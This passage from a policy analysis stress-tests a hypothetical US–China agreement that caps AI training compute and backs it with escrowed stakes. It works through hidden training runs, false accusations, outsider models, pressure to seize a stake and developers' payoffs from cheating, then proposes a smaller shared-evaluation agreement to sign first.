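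Each government controls exports the other wants. China has restricted rare earth exports, which American officials want returned to normal levels, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. In the illustration, each government releases its next shipment only after the other side's stake payments arrive.

Each of the five tests below starts from the agreement as signed and assumes that one of the three newest models fails its evaluations in year one, so the cap falls to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in month 12.

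### A hidden training run

Simulations by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that power monitoring would expose most training runs at a watched site within hours, so Alder uses an undeclared site. Getting the chips may not be hard, because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips are unaccounted for. In month 10, Alder starts training on 10,000 of them in a disused factory.

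| Month | What happens | Who decides | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | An engineer reports the factory. Inspectors enter and stop the chips, which have done about 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the cap | The inspection agency | Alder loses the use of the chips |
| 15 | A second team re-runs part of the work, interviews staff and confirms the breach | The inspection agency | Nobody loses any money yet |
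| 16 | The panel orders forfeiture and the holder pays | The panel | Alder loses $63 billion. Birch and Cedar share about $3 billion of it |
| 17 | Inspectors keep Alder's training chips switched off until it posts a new stake | Nobody, because the duty is automatic | Alder, or the US government on its behalf, ties up another $63 billion |

The run could have been larger. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. A run found in month 14 could therefore have started as early as month 5 and reached 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

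The reporting channel and the forfeit clause both work, but the exit clause fails because it makes Birch and Cedar wait for the panel's ruling before they can respond. By then, Alder has had two months to study the model it trained and may have kept a copy.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how such a delay can shorten the time an agreement is worth keeping. In the model, a leading country and a follower agree to a 36-month pause, and each can respond to a secret advance by resuming its own work. Under one set of assumptions, the pause remains worth keeping until month 18.9 if the response is immediate. With a one-month delay, it is worth keeping only until month 14.8, and with a two-month delay, until month 10.9, which is before the engineer in this example reports anything.

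One repair is to let Birch and Cedar respond in month 15, as soon as the second team confirms the breach. Each could then train one model as large as Alder's, under inspection. This increases the risk of starting a race by mistake. At the false-alarm rate calculated earlier for two independent checks, the agency has about a 5% chance of wrongly confirming a breach by one of the three developers during the agreement. The panel could later clear the accused developer, but the others would keep what they had learned.

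### A false accusation

In month 7, Birch tells the agency that Cedar is secretly training a model in a building that draws a steady 10 megawatts. Birch pays its $100 million deposit. The building turns out to be a data center that Cedar rents to serve its customers. Such sites are common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady demand.

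The first team's meter misclassifies the customers' work as training, and the agency orders Cedar to stop all 10,000 chips. In month 8, the second team re-runs a sample of the logged work, finds only customers' requests and lifts the order. Cedar's $42 billion stake stays in escrow throughout. The chips would have cost about $310 million at the 2025 price used earlier. If they last four years, a lost month costs Cedar about $6.5 million, plus whatever it owes its customers. In month 9, the panel finds that Birch made no effort to check who used the building and pays Cedar's losses from the deposit.

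The second check works, and the limit on what rivals can collect also works because Birch could have received only about $1 billion of Cedar's stake. The weak point is the rule that work must stop at a first alarm. Birch could time its next accusation for the week before Cedar releases a product, and might consider the delay worth $100 million.

Requiring a $1 billion deposit for any accusation beyond a party's first two in a year would make this tactic less useful. But an honest party that received a third good tip in the same year would have to risk $1 billion or wait, and a hidden run might finish in the meantime.

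### An outsider releases a larger model

In month 18, a company in a third country releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The company says it used 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the members' cap. Evaluators spend month 19 checking this claim. They can count the model's parameters but have to estimate how much data the company trained it on. In month 20, they confirm the figure and the cap rises to 10²⁶ for all three members. Nobody forfeits a stake, but the members have waited two months while the outsider was free to continue.

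The clause has a precedent in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited the American, British and Japanese navies. Under Article 21, reproduced by the New Zealand archive Papers Past, a member that felt threatened by an outsider's new warships could exceed its limit after telling the other members how much it needed to build and why. The others could then expand in proportion. Each member judged for itself whether the outsider was a threat. In the illustration, neutral evaluators decide, so Alder can't escape the cap by citing a foreign company's boast.

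The clause keeps the three members together, but the most reckless outsider now determines how high the cap goes. Members also can't get around the cap by training the outsider's model further. The cap counts compute used for earlier versions, so a member that did this would start with 10²⁶ FLOP already counted.

The two governments could fix this by denying chips and cloud computing to any non-member that exceeds the cap. They would have considerable leverage, because only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Even so, only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on AI chips, and only one would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. Denying access would lead to lost sales and disputes with friendly countries, and the model already released would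 remain available to everyone.

### Pressure to seize the stake

In month 16, after a military clash with China, the United States asks the neutral country to hand over Cedar's $63 billion. The panel has no power over the neutral country's government, which refuses in month 17. In month 18, the United States threatens the country with tariffs, and some members of its parliament propose a bill to permit the seizure. If the bill passes in month 19, Cedar loses $63 billion without breaking any promise. Cedar then has little reason to keep its promise or post another stake.

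Belgium has faced pressure of this kind over Russian central bank assets frozen at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for investors. Russia never posted the assets as a stake, but Euroclear's position resembles that of an escrow holder. The EU tried and failed to use the assets to support Ukraine in 2025, then took up the question again in 2026 (Euronews, *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets*, 2026). One option was to move about €200 billion to a separate entity outside Belgium (The Insider, *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion*, 2026). Prime Minister Bart De Wever, who had strongly opposed using the money, said in October that he was certain the European Commission would not propose it again (The Brussels Times, *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate*, 2026).

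Euroclear is also under pressure from the owner. A Moscow court ordered it to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November that no amount of its own capital would be enough to withstand a confiscation. She also said international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law (Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026)).

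An agreement could copy some protections from the Dutch treaty on Iran's security account. Besides giving the banks legal immunity, the treaty limited the account to paying the tribunal's awards, according to the Dutch legal database Overheid.nl. It also barred the bank from investing the money in the United States or Iran (Tractatenblad, 1981). In the illustration, similar clauses help the neutral government refuse in month 17 but fail in month 19, because a parliament willing to break a treaty can override them.

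The parties could limit the damage by dividing each stake equally among holders in three countries with different allies. One seizure would then take $21 billion of Cedar's money instead of $63 billion. But any of the three holders might refuse to pay a proper forfeit. If everyone expected one refusal, a cheat's expected loss in year two would fall from about $30 billion to $20 billion. The agreement should also require both guarantors to consent before anyone moves a stake, since the EU's option of moving Russia's assets was a step toward using them.

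### The gain outgrows the stake

In month 12, all three developers raise their stakes to $63 billion, as promised. Meanwhile, because of a better training method, Alder could now gain $50 billion from a secret run, up from $20 billion. Deterring Alder would now take a stake of about $104 billion. The evaluators point this out at the month 12 review, but every party must consent to a larger stake, and Alder refuses. By month 13, nobody has broken a promise or lost any money, but Birch and Cedar no longer have good reason to trust Alder.

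The top-up schedule fails because it follows revenue instead of the gain from cheating. Collecting more from Alder's income would be too slow. The Government of Algeria set up Iran's security account to receive half of each transfer of certain Iranian funds until it held $1 billion. If Alder's revenue has grown by half and it likewise pays half of that into escrow, it still needs nearly ten months to raise the missing $41 billion.

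Better inspections are a more practical repair. Raising the chance of detection from the usual 60% to 90%, and the chance of forfeiture from 80% to 95%, would make a $63 billion stake enough for year two. This would require more inspectors at smaller sites, with more access to the developers' secrets. The parties would need to arrange this before signing, because Alder could veto it at the review too.

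### Keeping or breaking the promise each year

The table compares each developer's payoff from keeping the agreement for a year with its payoff from breaking it, before any repairs to the agreement. A payoff of zero represents an open race. Alder values its rivals' restraint at a fixed $8 billion a year, Birch at $12 billion and Cedar at $10 billion. Posting the stake costs 6% of its value a year in lost earnings. Cheating in year one would gain Alder $20 billion, Birch $12 billion and Cedar $16 billion, and these gains grow 2.5-fold on each anniversary.

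| Payoff in billions of dollars | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps its promise | 5.5 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Alder breaks it | 5.3 | 24.0 | 81.7 |
| Birch keeps its promise | 9.5 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Birch breaks it | 1.3 | 8.0 | 35.7 |
| Cedar keeps its promise | 7.5 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Cedar breaks it | 3.3 | 16.0 | 58.7 |

All three developers do better by keeping the agreement in year one, though Alder's margin is small. In year two only Birch does better by keeping it, and in year three none of them do. A developer caught cheating might also lose its rivals' restraint in later years, but for Alder in year two that restraint is worth only $2.3 billion.

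Better inspections make the agreement hold in year two but not in year three. Deterring Alder in year three would still take a stake of $146 billion, which would cost Alder $8.8 billion a year to post. That is more than the $8 billion it gains from its rivals' restraint, so Alder would rather leave. If it valued that restraint twice as highly by then, staying would be worth the cost.

Gan finds a similar limit in a model where nobody posts a stake. Each country gets 1.0 if both race and 2.5, before monitoring costs, if both pause. If one secretly advances while the other keeps pausing, the cheat gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. The follower starts six months behind and learns most of what it knows from the leader, so at first it would need 12 months to catch up in secret. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which shortens the catch-up time to 8.6 months after one year and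 5.7 after two. Each side has to pay for more monitoring when there is less time to catch a cheat. After monitoring costs, pausing is worth 1.64 at the start, 1.30 after one year and 0.70 after two, when both would rather race.

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps Gan's pause going until month 31.8. A verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research keeps it going until month 25.5, because the research makes pausing together safer and so more valuable. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause could not start at the original monitoring cost. Just enough monitoring to deter cheating would fail to catch 68% of secret advances in time, so a government that misjudged its own interests could still do great harm.

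The payoffs in both examples are assumptions, so the dates are not forecasts. But the parties would probably do better to sign for 18 months and renew only if the stake and inspections had kept up.

### A smaller agreement to sign first

The same three developers could start with a one-year agreement to run shared evaluations, with no cap on training. Every quarter, each would test its newest public model in a sealed computing cluster that all three had inspected. Each would post a bond of $500 million and lose it for skipping a test, submitting a different model or leaking the questions. The holder and panel would do the same jobs as in the full agreement. At 6%, the bond would cost each developer $30 million a year. If a developer that cheated had an 85% chance of losing the bond, it would deter any cheating worth less than $425 million.

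This fits what the governments are already discussing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that one of the most valuable results of American and Chinese talks on AI would be shared methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Less sensitive exchanges could go through unofficial talks. Because nobody would promise to build or sell less, the antitrust risk would also be much lower.

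Practicing first has a Cold War precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. This Joint Verification Experiment helped later arms control agreements, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Shih and colleagues examine how the United States and China could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims they can check. "This is the model our customers use" would be a good claim to start with.

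A successful year would show that the developers can agree on tests, that inspectors can get visas, and that the holder returns the money on time. It would show less about false alarms, because twelve tests without one would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 22%. The parties would need about 300 such tests to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, so they should run many practice checks between the quarterly ones.

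The smaller agreement would not show whether inspectors can find 10,000 hidden chips, because it wouldn't require them to look. It also would not show whether a neutral country would protect $63 billion during a military crisis, or whether Alder would give up a $50 billion gain. When only $500 million is at stake, a developer may behave well because it has too little to gain by cheating.
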